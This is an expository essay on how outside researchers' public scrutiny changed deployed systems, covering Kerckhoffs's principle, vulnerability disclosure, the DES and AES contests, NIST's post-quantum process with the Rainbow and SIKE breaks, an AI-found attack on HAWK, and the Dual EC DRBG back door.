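# How public technical scrutiny by outside researchers has changed deployed system designs

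## How outsiders test a design and get it changed

In public technical scrutiny, outside researchers, who work for neither a system's maker nor its owner, examine the system's design and are free to publish what they find. The practice is most developed in cryptography, where the designers of a new cipher expect outsiders to attack it for years before anyone relies on it. Outside researchers have also examined voting machines, the code behind Swiss internet voting, Covid-19 contact-tracing apps and commercial machine-learning products. Some of this work changed deployed systems, meaning systems in real use or formally chosen for use, while some exposed serious flaws but changed very little.

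AI companies now publish documents that outsiders can examine in a similar way. A system card accompanies a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Examples of outside criticism changing designs in other fields make it easier to judge how much outsiders can do with these documents.

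### From publication to repair

Five steps lead from an open design to a changed one.

1. An artefact becomes available. The artefact is whatever outsiders can examine or run: a specification, source code, a machine, test data, a transcript. A specification, program or argument that anyone can read without signing an agreement is a published design.
2. An outsider finds a flaw in it.
3. The outsider demonstrates the flaw. A demonstration that others can repeat, and that shows the system failing to do what its makers promised, is a break.
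4. A decision-maker acts. This is the body able to change, refuse or withdraw the design: a standards body, a certifier, a court, the owner of a platform, or the maker itself.
5. Somebody checks the repair, preferably somebody who did not write it.

An outsider can test a design with very few resources. In his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (2002) described how the Japanese cryptographer Tsutomu Matsumoto and his students made a plastic mould of a finger, filled it with gelatin and pressed the result against commercial fingerprint readers. The readers accepted the fake about 80 per cent of the time. A fake made from only a print left on glass worked equally well. The supplies cost about $10, and the attacks reliably fooled all eleven products Matsumoto tried. Schneier thought this was enough to scrap the systems. He predicted that the manufacturers would instead say that the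 attack did not really work, that it did not apply to them, or that they had already fixed the problem.

Those replies are why the last two steps need separate attention. A maker who denies a break does nothing about it, and an announced fix remains an unverified claim if nobody is allowed to test it. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain issued joint advice to software suppliers, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). It recommends showing the fix to the researcher who reported the flaw, to confirm that it works. It also recommends that suppliers search their products for other flaws of the same class, since a repair can block the demonstrated attack but leave similar ones possible.

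Decision-makers can also run out of time. In the same week as the joint advice, the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that the volume of disclosures AI makes possible was overwhelming software maintainers. Finding flaws easily does not help much if reports reach the fourth step faster than anyone can work through them.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Publishing a design also reveals it to attackers. Cryptographers accept this because of Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cryptographic system should stay secure even when an enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret value that its users choose and can replace. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's later, blunter version: "the enemy knows the system".

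The rule comes from *La cryptographie militaire*, which Auguste Kerckhoffs published in a French military journal in 1883. The paper lists six requirements for an army's cipher. Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, and he had a low opinion of the ciphers then in use. He recounted that during the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch reached the French war ministry on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer deciphered the dispatch within hours.

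His second requirement was that only the key should need to be secret. The tables, codebooks and devices had to be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. An army has to give these to many people and could lose a copy in any battle. Changing a lost key is also much easier than replacing a whole system after losing a codebook. Kerckhoffs went further than this principle required and urged the ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, students could describe to anyone, and neighbouring countries could copy. He argued that officers who had studied how to break ciphers would stop making the blunders that give keys away.

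The principle requires that a design remain secure if it is published, not that anyone publish it. The case for publishing rests on what reviewers contribute. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that shaped how engineers think about security, Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that once protection depends on keys, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check it too. They added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

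Schneier thought publishing a design was useful only if a community was able and willing to evaluate it, and if others on the same side built similar systems and could learn from the mistakes. He doubted that missile guidance met the second condition, because publication would teach potential enemies and hardly anyone else. He also wrote that he could not think of one cryptographic system developed in secret in which cryptographers had found no flaws after it was published. This is a practitioner's recollection rather than a count, and it is weaker evidence against secrecy than it sounds, because he thought almost all cryptographic systems were insecure, presumably including most of those developed in public. His remark does support the value of years of review.

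The legal scholar Peter Swire, in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), compared how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. He argued that secrecy helps most against a first attack, such as an assault on a base whose traps the enemy has never seen. It helps much less when attackers can easily probe again and again and learn from each attempt, as they can with encryption algorithms, firewalls and mass-market software. Cryptography, unlike most other fields, also lets a designer use mathematics to put all the necessary secrets into a key. Schneier contrasted this with airline security, which has dozens of secrets, from the construction of the cockpit door to the screening rules, and no obvious way to reduce them to one. The less a system resembles cryptography, the more plausibly its owner can argue against publication.

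### Keys, hashes and discrete logarithms

Three technical ideas recur in the cases, and small numbers are enough to explain them.

A very old cipher moves each letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places. The method is public and the number is the secret key, so with key 3, CAB becomes FDE. Only 25 keys change anything, so an enemy who knows the method can try them all in a few minutes. More possible keys mean more work. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a four-letter password, which has 26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976 possibilities. Guessing these by hand at a terminal is tedious, but a computer making a million guesses a second can try them all in under half a second. With ten letters, the same computer needs more than four years. Modern ciphers commonly use keys of 128 binary digits, which allow about 3.4 × 10^38 values. Their designers promise, roughly, that no attack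 does much better than trying every key, so cryptographers count a substantially faster method as a break even when it is still far too slow to use.

A one-way hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. Anyone can compute the output, but nobody should be able to work back from an output to an input that produces it, or to find two inputs with the same output (a collision). A bad hash might number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, add them up and keep the last two digits. CAT and ACT then collide, because both give 3 + 1 + 20 = 24, and anyone can invent more words that add up to 24. The output also has to be long enough. With only 100 possible outputs, even a perfectly scrambled hash will probably produce a collision among 13 random inputs. Real hash functions give outputs of about 256 binary digits, which makes a chance collision practically impossible.

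Hashes let a computer check a password without storing it. The computer keeps the password's hash, applies the same hash function to whatever the user types and compares the results. The function can be public. Saltzer and Schroeder, who described this arrangement, warned that it is hard to measure how difficult such a function is to reverse. Most modern cryptography has the same problem. Proofs can relate one assumption to another, but much of the evidence that a problem is hard is that capable people have long tried in public to solve it and failed.

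The discrete logarithm problem is one of these hard problems. Choose a prime number, say 17, and do all arithmetic by keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Choose a base g = 3. To compute 3^11, square repeatedly: 3^2 = 9, then 3^4 = 81, which leaves 13, then 3^8 = 169, which leaves 16. Since 11 = 8 + 2 + 1, multiply 16 × 9 × 3 = 432, which leaves 7. That took five multiplications. Now go the other way: for which x does 3^x leave 7? The successive powers of 3 run 3, 9, 10, 13, 5, 15, 11, 16, 14, 8, 7, and the order gives no hint of where 7 will turn up. With 17 one simply tries every x. With a suitable prime of more than 600 digits, computing g^x still takes only a few thousand multiplications, while no publicly known method recovers x on an ordinary computer in any practical time. (A large enough quantum computer could do it.)

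This lopsidedness also lets a designer publish a system's constants while hiding a secret about them. Suppose the constants are 3 and 7. The designer may have picked 7 at random, or may have picked the exponent 11 first and computed 7 from it. With numbers as large as real systems use, an outsider cannot tell which. If the system is safe only if nobody knows the exponent linking the constants, the outsider has good reason to ask where they came from.

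### Audits, penetration tests and bug bounties

Makers have other ways of getting outsiders to look for flaws. In a private audit, the owner hires the reviewers, decides what they see and receives the report, which may never become public. A penetration test is a simulated attack that the owner authorises. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* describes a process that begins with an agreed scope and ends with a written record of findings and recommended repairs. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, which explains a US federal security control, notes that such a test measures a system's resistance to attack within set limits of time, resources and skill. In a bug bounty, as CISA (2024) defines it, the owner offers money to members of the public who find and report vulnerabilities in specific systems.

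Hired testers can find problems that public scrutiny misses, because the owner can show them live systems and internal documents. But the owner also decides what they test. CISA tells suppliers to make the permitted scope as wide as possible, because arbitrary limits do not constrain attackers. When the report stays private, a second team cannot repeat the work, and customers cannot find out whether the owner acted on the findings. A maker can combine public scrutiny with paid testing, for instance by publishing its code and paying for reports of flaws in it. To judge a finding, readers need to know who chose the target, who could publish the results, and whether anyone else could repeat the test.

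### Coordinated and full disclosure

Disclosure means telling the maker, the public or both about a flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has long mediated between people who find software flaws and the companies that have to fix them. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* sorts the options by how much becomes public and when. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately, including a working attack, and the maker gets a day's warning at most. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker first and the two publish together on an agreed date, usually leaving out details that would make an attack easy. Under no disclosure, everything stays private, sometimes because the finder has signed an agreement to keep quiet.

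Many people still say "responsible disclosure", typically when the finder sets a deadline. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* avoids the phrase because makers and finders each apply it to themselves. Makers consider it irresponsible to publish a flaw before a patch exists, while finders consider it irresponsible to take so long to patch it.

There is evidence that full disclosure helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws that became public by full and by limited disclosure, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster, made them reach more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack after the report. This is a reason not to publish everything at once as a habit, but it leaves open how a finder should deal with a maker who will not act, because the threat of publication is most of the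 leverage an outsider has. CERT/CC prefers coordination but accepts that a coordinated case may turn into full disclosure if the parties cannot agree on a date. Staying silent for long is also risky, since CISA warns that attackers may discover the same flaw independently and that a secret shared by many tends to leak.

All of this assumes a product with a maker who can fix it quietly. No single company can repair a published standard, which thousands of companies may have built into their products, so criticism of standards tends to happen in the open. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues federal cryptographic standards, posts its drafts for public comment, for at least 90 days if the draft is a new formal standard. NIST (2016) commits to publishing the comments along with its answers.

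### Grades of change, and who caused them

The word "change" covers four outcomes here: a patch, a redesign, a withdrawal and a changed rule. A patch removes the demonstrated flaw but leaves the design alone. For example, the makers of the fingerprint readers could have responded to Matsumoto's gelatin finger with a software update that rejects anything as dry as gelatin. That would work until an attacker thought to moisten the fake, which helped against some of the readers Matsumoto tested. A redesign alters the structure that made the flaw possible, perhaps by requiring a PIN as well as a finger. A withdrawal takes the system out of use or stops it from entering use. A changed rule binds systems beyond the one that failed, as when a certifier requires every future reader to pass a fake-finger test. One break can produce several of these outcomes. They can't be strictly ranked, because a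 new rule can outlast any patch and still leave the faulty readers in use.

It is harder to establish that criticism caused a change than to identify the change. Timing comes first because it is easy to check. A decision made before a break was published cannot be a response to it, unless the researcher had warned the decision-maker privately. The right order proves little by itself. The decision-maker's stated reasons are stronger evidence, particularly when they are specific and embarrassing, though an institution may also credit its critics for something it already meant to do. Cost, a press scandal, an election or a product's scheduled replacement may also explain the change. The most informative evidence is a comparable case without the change. If two authorities use the same machine and read the same report, but only one withdraws the machine, the report was not enough to cause the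 withdrawal by itself, and it is worth finding out how the authorities differed.

In November 2013 NIST announced a review of how it develops cryptographic standards, after news reports had called the process into question. It held public comment periods in February 2014 and January 2015, an advisory committee convened a panel of experts, and NIST published the revised procedures in March 2016. They include a principle of "global acceptability", which NIST says it added in response to public comments. That statement and the timing are fairly good evidence that outsiders influenced this principle. However, American companies sell products built on these standards worldwide, so NIST had a commercial motive to reassure foreign buyers even without the comments. News reports were the immediate trigger for the review as a whole, so researchers can be credited only for what they contributed to those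 reports and to the later comments.

Such a judgement is possible only because NIST publishes its reasons, as its procedures promise for every substantive change to a draft. A company under no such obligation can repair a flaw without disclosing it, which security people call a silent fix. The researcher's influence is then invisible from outside, so a history that relies on published reasons will undercount it.

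## Competitions that let outsiders attack candidate cryptographic standards

In the 1970s, the US government issued a cipher standard and waited for critics to find its faults. Since the late 1990s, it has mostly invited critics to attack the candidates for new ciphers before it chooses one.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM supplied one, and the bureau adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The algorithm was public, but IBM had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, and neither would disclose the criteria behind the cipher's substitution tables, which do much of the scrambling. Critics suspected a hidden weakness. They also thought the 56-bit key was too short, since a version of IBM's earlier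 cipher Lucifer had used 128 bits.

Outsiders could assess the 56-bit key without knowing the secret criteria. It has 2^56 possible values, about 7.2 × 10^16. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It would try every key in about 20 hours and find the right one in half that time on average. They estimated its price at $20 million, which worked out to roughly $5,000 per recovered key over the machine's working life. The bureau had held workshops on the criticisms in 1976, but it disputed the cost estimate and kept the key length.

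In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, searched for a DES key with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine found the key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. NIST had already announced in January 1997 that it would seek a replacement for DES, but the demonstration made DES much harder to defend in the meantime.

The suspicion about the tables turned out to be wrong. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that the designers had chosen the tables to resist differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique that outside researchers published only around 1990. The critics were right about the weakness they could check with arithmetic, but they worried about the tables for years because nobody would explain the design.

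### The AES contest

NIST ran an open contest to choose the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Each entry had to handle keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Its designers had to supply a full specification, working code, the reasoning behind the design and any attacks they knew of. They also had to agree to let everyone use the cipher without royalties if it won. In August 1998, NIST accepted 15 candidates, published them and invited the public to attack them.

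Rival designers in the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) competition had an obvious motive to attack each other's ciphers, and many were among the best code-breakers available. A group that included Schneier found an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, during the conference at which its designers presented it. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) cites an estimate that about a third of the 15 entries were publicly broken within a year. In August 1999 NIST named five finalists: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and it published the standard in November 2001. NIST considered all five finalists secure enough, so speed and ease of implementation largely decided the result.

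### The post-quantum process

Most public-key cryptography depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or solving the discrete logarithm problem, and a large quantum computer would solve both. In December 2016 NIST asked for replacement key-encapsulation mechanisms, which let two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, and digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. NIST received 82 submissions, accepted 69 into the first round and posted those 69 for public review (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022, *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*).

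Bernstein counts 21 candidates that attackers had broken by the end of the first round, meaning that an attack took less work than trying every AES-128 key. One attack recovered the secret of a scheme called Edon-K in under a minute. Another, on CFPKM, took less time than the designers' own software needed for legitimate use.

In January 2019 NIST kept 26 candidates, some of them mergers of earlier entries. It rejected the submissions based on RSA, and one other, as too inefficient. Bernstein complains that it never explained 17 other rejections. In July 2020 NIST cut the field to seven finalists, which it considered closest to ready, and eight alternates, which were slower or needed more study. Researchers had found serious attacks on several of the eleven candidates it dropped. Not all of the attackers were independent of NIST, since three of the four people who broke LEDAcrypt, one of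 the eleven, also co-wrote NIST's third-round report.

NIST eliminated seven of the remaining fifteen candidates in the third round, but only two because of outright breaks. An attack undermined the basic design of GeMSS, a signature scheme, and any repair would have changed it too much or made it unacceptably slow. The attack described below broke Rainbow, another signature scheme. NIST rejected Picnic partly because outsiders had found weaknesses in its unusual cipher, which left NIST unable to estimate Picnic's security with confidence. FrodoKEM was too slow. NIST chose Kyber over three similar schemes, NTRU, Saber and NTRU Prime, after a comparison that also took patents into account.

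In July 2022 NIST selected Kyber for key encapsulation, and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. It sent four more key-encapsulation schemes, BIKE, Classic McEliece, HQC and SIKE, to a fourth round.

Scrutiny also led teams to repair their candidates. HQC's designers dropped a set of parameters after an attack, and the SPHINCS+ team corrected a flaw in its security proof. NIST allowed small changes like these between rounds but not major redesigns, so a candidate with a deep flaw could not stay in the competition.

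### How Rainbow fell

A Rainbow public key is a list of quadratic equations. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, Beullens attacked a version with 64 equations in 96 unknowns, each of which could take 16 values. To sign a message, the signer hashes it into 64 target values and finds values for the unknowns that produce those targets. Anyone can check the signature by substituting its numbers into the equations. Finding a signature without the private key is hard because the equations multiply the unknowns together.

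The signer knows a secret 32-dimensional set of inputs for which every equation gives zero. The signer builds the equations around this set so that anyone who knows it can sign by solving linear equations, which is easy. An attacker who finds a single non-zero member of the set can recover the rest.

The attack by Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, begins with a standard trick for turning quadratic expressions into linear ones. With ordinary numbers, if f(x) = x², then f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y) = 2xy. Setting x to 5 gives 10y, which is linear in y.

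1. Pick a random input x and apply the trick to all 64 equations. This gives 64 linear expressions in y.
2. Bet that some non-zero member of the secret set makes all of them zero. Normally 64 conditions on a 32-dimensional set would make this hopeless. But Rainbow's structure confines the results for secret inputs to a space of only 32 dimensions, so there are effectively 32 conditions, and the bet succeeds about one time in 15.
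3. Use the 64 linear equations to eliminate 64 of the 96 unknowns. With one more shortcut, this leaves 63 quadratic equations in 31 unknowns. Having twice as many equations as unknowns makes the system much easier to solve, and a laptop needs 3 hours and 32 minutes.
4. If there is no solution, the bet has failed, so pick another x. On average the attack needs 15.06 tries, or about 53 hours.
5. From the one secret member, compute the whole set. This strips off Rainbow's outer layer and leaves a smaller scheme that an older attack breaks quickly.

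The 53-hour figure applies to the smallest parameters from the second round. Rainbow's designers had since enlarged them slightly, and Beullens estimated that breaking the newer version would take about 256 times as much work. That is about a year and a half on one laptop, which is still far too little security for a signature scheme. The attack also weakened the larger versions, but breaking them remained far from practical.

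Beullens had already published a weaker attack earlier in the third round. The Rainbow team replied that its parameters still met NIST's requirements, and the scheme stayed in the contest. NIST dropped it after the second attack. The other two signature finalists, Dilithium and Falcon, both relied on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST therefore promoted SPHINCS+, an alternate that relies only on hash functions, and announced a new call for signature schemes. NIST had first raised the idea of a new call in July 2020, but Rainbow's elimination probably made both steps more urgent.

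### How SIKE fell

SIKE was a key-encapsulation scheme built on a protocol from 2011. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) describes it as a pair of secret walks. The walks cross an enormous map on which each place is an elliptic curve (a kind of equation) and each road is a rule for turning one curve into another. Alice and Bob start at the same place, take separate secret routes, and publish their endpoints. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's endpoint. Both arrive at the same final place, which serves as their shared key. An eavesdropper sees the two endpoints but knows neither route.

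The second walk must match the first, which is difficult because Bob defines his route by two reference points on the starting curve. To continue from Alice's endpoint, he needs to know where her route carried those points, so she publishes their new positions. Bob does the same for Alice's reference points. Without this information, Alice and Bob would not arrive at the same place.

In the smallest version of SIKE, Bob's secret is a 137-digit number in base 3, and each digit determines one step of his route, so there are about 10^65 possible routes. Someone who has only the endpoint cannot tell a right first step from a wrong one. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of the Catholic University of Leuven, found that the published points let an attacker test each step separately. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) sets out the method.

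1. Guess the first digit or two of Bob's secret, and take the corresponding steps.
2. If the guess is right, a route of known length leads from here to Bob's endpoint, and it carries known reference points to the positions Bob published.
3. Combine Bob's endpoint with a second curve, computed from the current place, into a two-dimensional surface. Then walk from surface to surface, using the published points as directions.
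4. Check where this walk ends. By a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, a right guess leads to a surface that splits back into two elliptic curves. Such surfaces are extremely rare, so a wrong guess almost never leads to one. A single calculation, which gives zero if the surface splits, settles the matter.
5. Keep the digits that pass, and repeat for the next ones.

The attack is like opening a combination lock whose wheels click when they reach the right position. A lock with 137 wheels of three positions each has about 10^65 combinations, but a thief who can hear each wheel click needs at most 411 trials.

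On 30 July 2022 a user called Doge Protocol reported Castryck and Decru's attack on NIST's public forum, in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022). The attack took 62 minutes on one processor core for the smallest parameters and, according to Sutherland, about 20 hours for the largest. Castryck and Decru released their code, so others could repeat the attack immediately. Nine days later, Pope (2022) described a new implementation in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*. By the time Castryck and Decru published *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023), they had cut the time for the smallest parameters to about ten minutes.

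NIST had advanced SIKE to the fourth round only 25 days before the break. Alagic and colleagues had called it promising but in need of further study. They knew of attacks that used the published points against variants of the protocol, but saw no effect on SIKE. The attack used Kani's theorem, which had been in print for 25 years. Castryck told Quanta Magazine that once he and Decru realised the theorem applied, the attack took a day or two. Kristin Lauter, who had helped develop this branch of cryptography and had worked on the surfaces used in the attack, said "shame on me for not thinking about it". Years of public review are weaker evidence of security if hardly anyone who knows the relevant mathematics has thought of applying it.

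After the break, SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure, and NIST stopped considering it. That left three candidates for a second key-encapsulation standard, all based on error-correcting codes, and NIST chose one of them, HQC, in March 2025.

### Does selection lower the risk?

Bernstein asked whether the contest's early choices were safer than the pool they came from. He counted how many of the 69 original submissions had been publicly broken by November 2023, using the smallest parameters proposed for each. He assumed that doubtful cases were safe.

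| Group of submissions | Broken by November 2023 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 69 in the first round | 33 | 48% |
| The 48 still unbroken when that round ended | 12 | 25% |
| The 28 that NIST kept for the second round | 10 | 36% |

The last two rows are awkward for NIST, which kept 28 of the 48 survivors, including ten of the twelve that later failed. If each submission failed independently, a random choice of 28 would do this badly less than one time in a hundred. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes and that fast schemes may be less secure. He had a stake in the question because he co-designed several candidates, including NTRU Prime, which NIST had rejected.

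He acknowledges, however, that the submissions did not fail independently. One paper broke four of the ten, and another broke two that had merged into LEDAcrypt. Counting attacks rather than submissions gives about six failures, too few to say much about NIST's judgement. Bernstein also raises the possibility that selection may attract attackers. Rainbow gives this some support, since Beullens writes that work on breaking the scheme had settled down after 2008 and revived when it entered the contest.

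The usual reply to such figures is that a contest exists to produce breaks. David Jao, who co-invented the protocol behind SIKE, told Quanta Magazine that "at least it got broken now". The reply is a good one as far as the final outcome goes, since none of the ten failures became a standard. But surviving a round or two doesn't make a scheme safe. A quarter of the schemes that survived the first round have since failed, and SIKE lasted more than four years in the contest. If NIST had standardised SIKE in July 2022, the same attack would have broken a standard. Bernstein did not compare contests with other ways of choosing, so his figures cannot show whether contests are worse.

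### The process in late 2026

NIST (2024) issued the first three standards on 13 August 2024. Kyber became ML-KEM, Dilithium became ML-DSA and SPHINCS+ became SLH-DSA. NIST expected a draft HQC standard within about a year of choosing the algorithm, but its October 2026 transition report still listed the standard as under development, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). ML-KEM is therefore the only finished post-quantum standard for key encapsulation.

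After two rounds of the new call for signatures, NIST advanced nine candidates to a third in May 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). HAWK was the only one based on lattices. In July the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that cut HAWK's effective key strength in half. Because strength is measured in bits, halving it reduces a job of 2^128 steps to one of 2^64. The model found the attack in about 60 hours, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's staff chose the project, supplied the computing power and checked the result extensively, but the company said the model had largely done the research itself.

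The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported that HAWK would need keys twice as large to restore its security, which would remove much of its appeal. A newsletter from the security firm zkSecurity said the attack was enough to take HAWK out of the competition, but this one-line remark is weak evidence that HAWK was formally withdrawn. The same AI model also improved an attack on a version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, but the full cipher is unaffected.

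On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm aimed at module lattices, the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It had shown the work to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. Their assessment, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), found that against the standards the new algorithm needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreed that it does not break lattice-based cryptography. The worry is that enlarging the keys would add much less security against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects further improvements to the attack but does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break.

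The algorithm exploits the added structure that makes these schemes fast. FrodoKEM avoids that structure. Alagic and colleagues had rejected it for its poor performance, but noted that it could stay secure even if schemes built on structured lattices were broken. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, which CIRG counts as meaningful evidence in their favour. If AI systems can search for attacks this quickly, a failed search by a strong model may become as informative as years of human review.

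CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources. It also urges NIST to standardise more schemes with different mathematical foundations, even if they are less efficient. Bureaucracy Times reports that NIST has no current plans for another key encapsulation backup beyond HQC.

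## Analysing a standard while it is drafted and after it is issued

Most standards are written by a committee that produces a single draft, invites comments and publishes the result, rather than chosen through a contest. A flaw is easiest to fix at the draft stage, when few products depend on the standard. Academics analysed TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic, while it was still being written, and the next draft fixed a serious flaw they had found. The ciphers in TETRA, a radio standard for police forces, stayed secret for decades. When researchers first analysed them publicly, they found weaknesses in equipment already in use around the world.

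Early criticism isn't always enough to stop a flawed standard, though. Critics of Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator, found both of its main flaws before NIST issued it in 2006, but NIST did not advise against using it until 2013.

### How Dual EC DRBG works

Computers need numbers that nobody can guess, above all for secret keys. They collect a little physical randomness and feed it to a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that expands it into a long stream of numbers. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state, and repeatedly computes an output from it, then replaces the state. Some outputs become keys, while others are sent openly over the network, so nobody should be able to work out the state from an output.

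Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding a point P to itself s times gives the point sP. Recovering s from P and sP is a form of the discrete logarithm problem. The standard supplies two fixed points, P and Q. In the smallest version, a generator in state s does two things:

1. It computes sQ, takes the x-coordinate, removes the top 16 of its 256 bits and outputs the other 240.
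2. It computes sP and takes the x-coordinate as its next state.

Now suppose that somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, set out how that person can exploit a single output:

1. Try all 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits. About half of them give the x-coordinate of a real point on the curve, and one of these points is sQ.
2. Multiply each candidate by d. For the right candidate this gives d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, and the x-coordinate of sP is the next state.
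3. Use each candidate state to predict the next few bits of output, and discard the ones that predict wrongly.

The attacker can then compute everything the generator will produce from that state, including the secret keys.

The same trick works with powers in place of multiples, as in the earlier discrete logarithm example, which used remainders after division by 17. Let Q be 3 and P be 7, so that d is 11. A generator in state 6 outputs the remainder of 3^6, which is 15, and moves to the state given by the remainder of 7^6, which is 9. An attacker who sees the 15 and knows d can find the new state by computing 15^11, which also leaves 9. The attacker can then predict the next output, the remainder of 3^9, which is 14.

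A designer can rule out a hidden d by deriving the points from a public string with a hash function. The standard did not explain where its Q came from.

### The warnings about Dual EC

The NSA supplied Dual EC to a committee that was writing a standard for the American financial industry, and NIST based its own standard on the committee's text. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had vetoed a more open way of generating Q, and that he was not allowed to discuss the idea publicly. Kelsey said ten years later that he had not seen at the time why this mattered.

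In January 2005 two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom applied for a patent that described the back door and ways of avoiding it. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft raised the problem with the committee the same year. Few people heard these warnings. The financial standard cost money to read, and Kelsey later conceded that its public review had been "not very public".

NIST put its own draft online in December 2005. In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that the generator's outputs were biased. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved on his attack. Gjøsteen thought the practical damage was modest, but a random number generator's output should not be measurably different from random. Discarding more bits of each output would have stopped these attacks and made the back door impractical to use. NIST published the standard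 in June 2006 without fixing the bias.

The drafters responded to the worry about a back door by adding instructions for generating alternative points. But the standard advised against using alternative points, and NIST would validate only products that used the original ones. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, said that nobody seemed ever to have used alternative points.

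In August 2007 Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow presented the problem at the main American cryptography conference. Their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, describe an experiment in which they chose a secret number, made their own Q from it and attacked the resulting generator. In every run, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They said that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door, and that they did not know whether the designer knew the secret number for the official Q. They suggested discarding about half of each output, or generating a new random Q for each generator.

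Schneier then told readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote back that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, or ever would, and that it was not withdrawing the algorithm.

The matter rested there until September 2013, when newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard adopted in 2006. Within days NIST (2013) strongly recommended against using Dual EC and admitted that the question about the points had come up during development. The security company RSA, whose BSAFE software library used Dual EC by default, had warned its customers by 19 September, according to an update to the cryptographer Matthew Green's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). NIST issued a draft revision without the algorithm in April 2014 and the final version in 2015.

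### Why the 2007 warning achieved so little

The main obstacle to removing Dual EC was that critics were expected to prove it had a trapdoor. Shumow and Ferguson could break a generator that used their own Q, but only someone who knew d could demonstrate the attack on the official one. NIST took the lack of proof as a reason to keep the algorithm. Its staff later told a panel of outside experts that they had asked whether they thought there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. The second question was much easier to answer, because the standard contained three alternatives and Dual EC was thousands of times slower.

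NIST also lacked the expertise to overrule the NSA, which had supplied the algorithm. Edward Felten of Princeton, a member of the panel NIST consulted in 2014, reported that nobody on NIST's staff at the time had specialised in elliptic curves. In one internal draft, Kelsey admitted to "blowing smoke" about Dual EC's security and asked somebody who understood the attacks to step in. The NSA, which did have the expertise, wanted the original points kept because the Defense Department was already using them. It also told NIST that the bias did not need fixing, and NIST accepted this.

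Some people outside NIST also doubted the danger. A November 2007 blog discussion, *Is there a backdoor in NIST’s SP800-90 Dual Ec pseudorandom number generator?*, includes the opinion that a back door was unlikely and the accusation unfair to the NSA.

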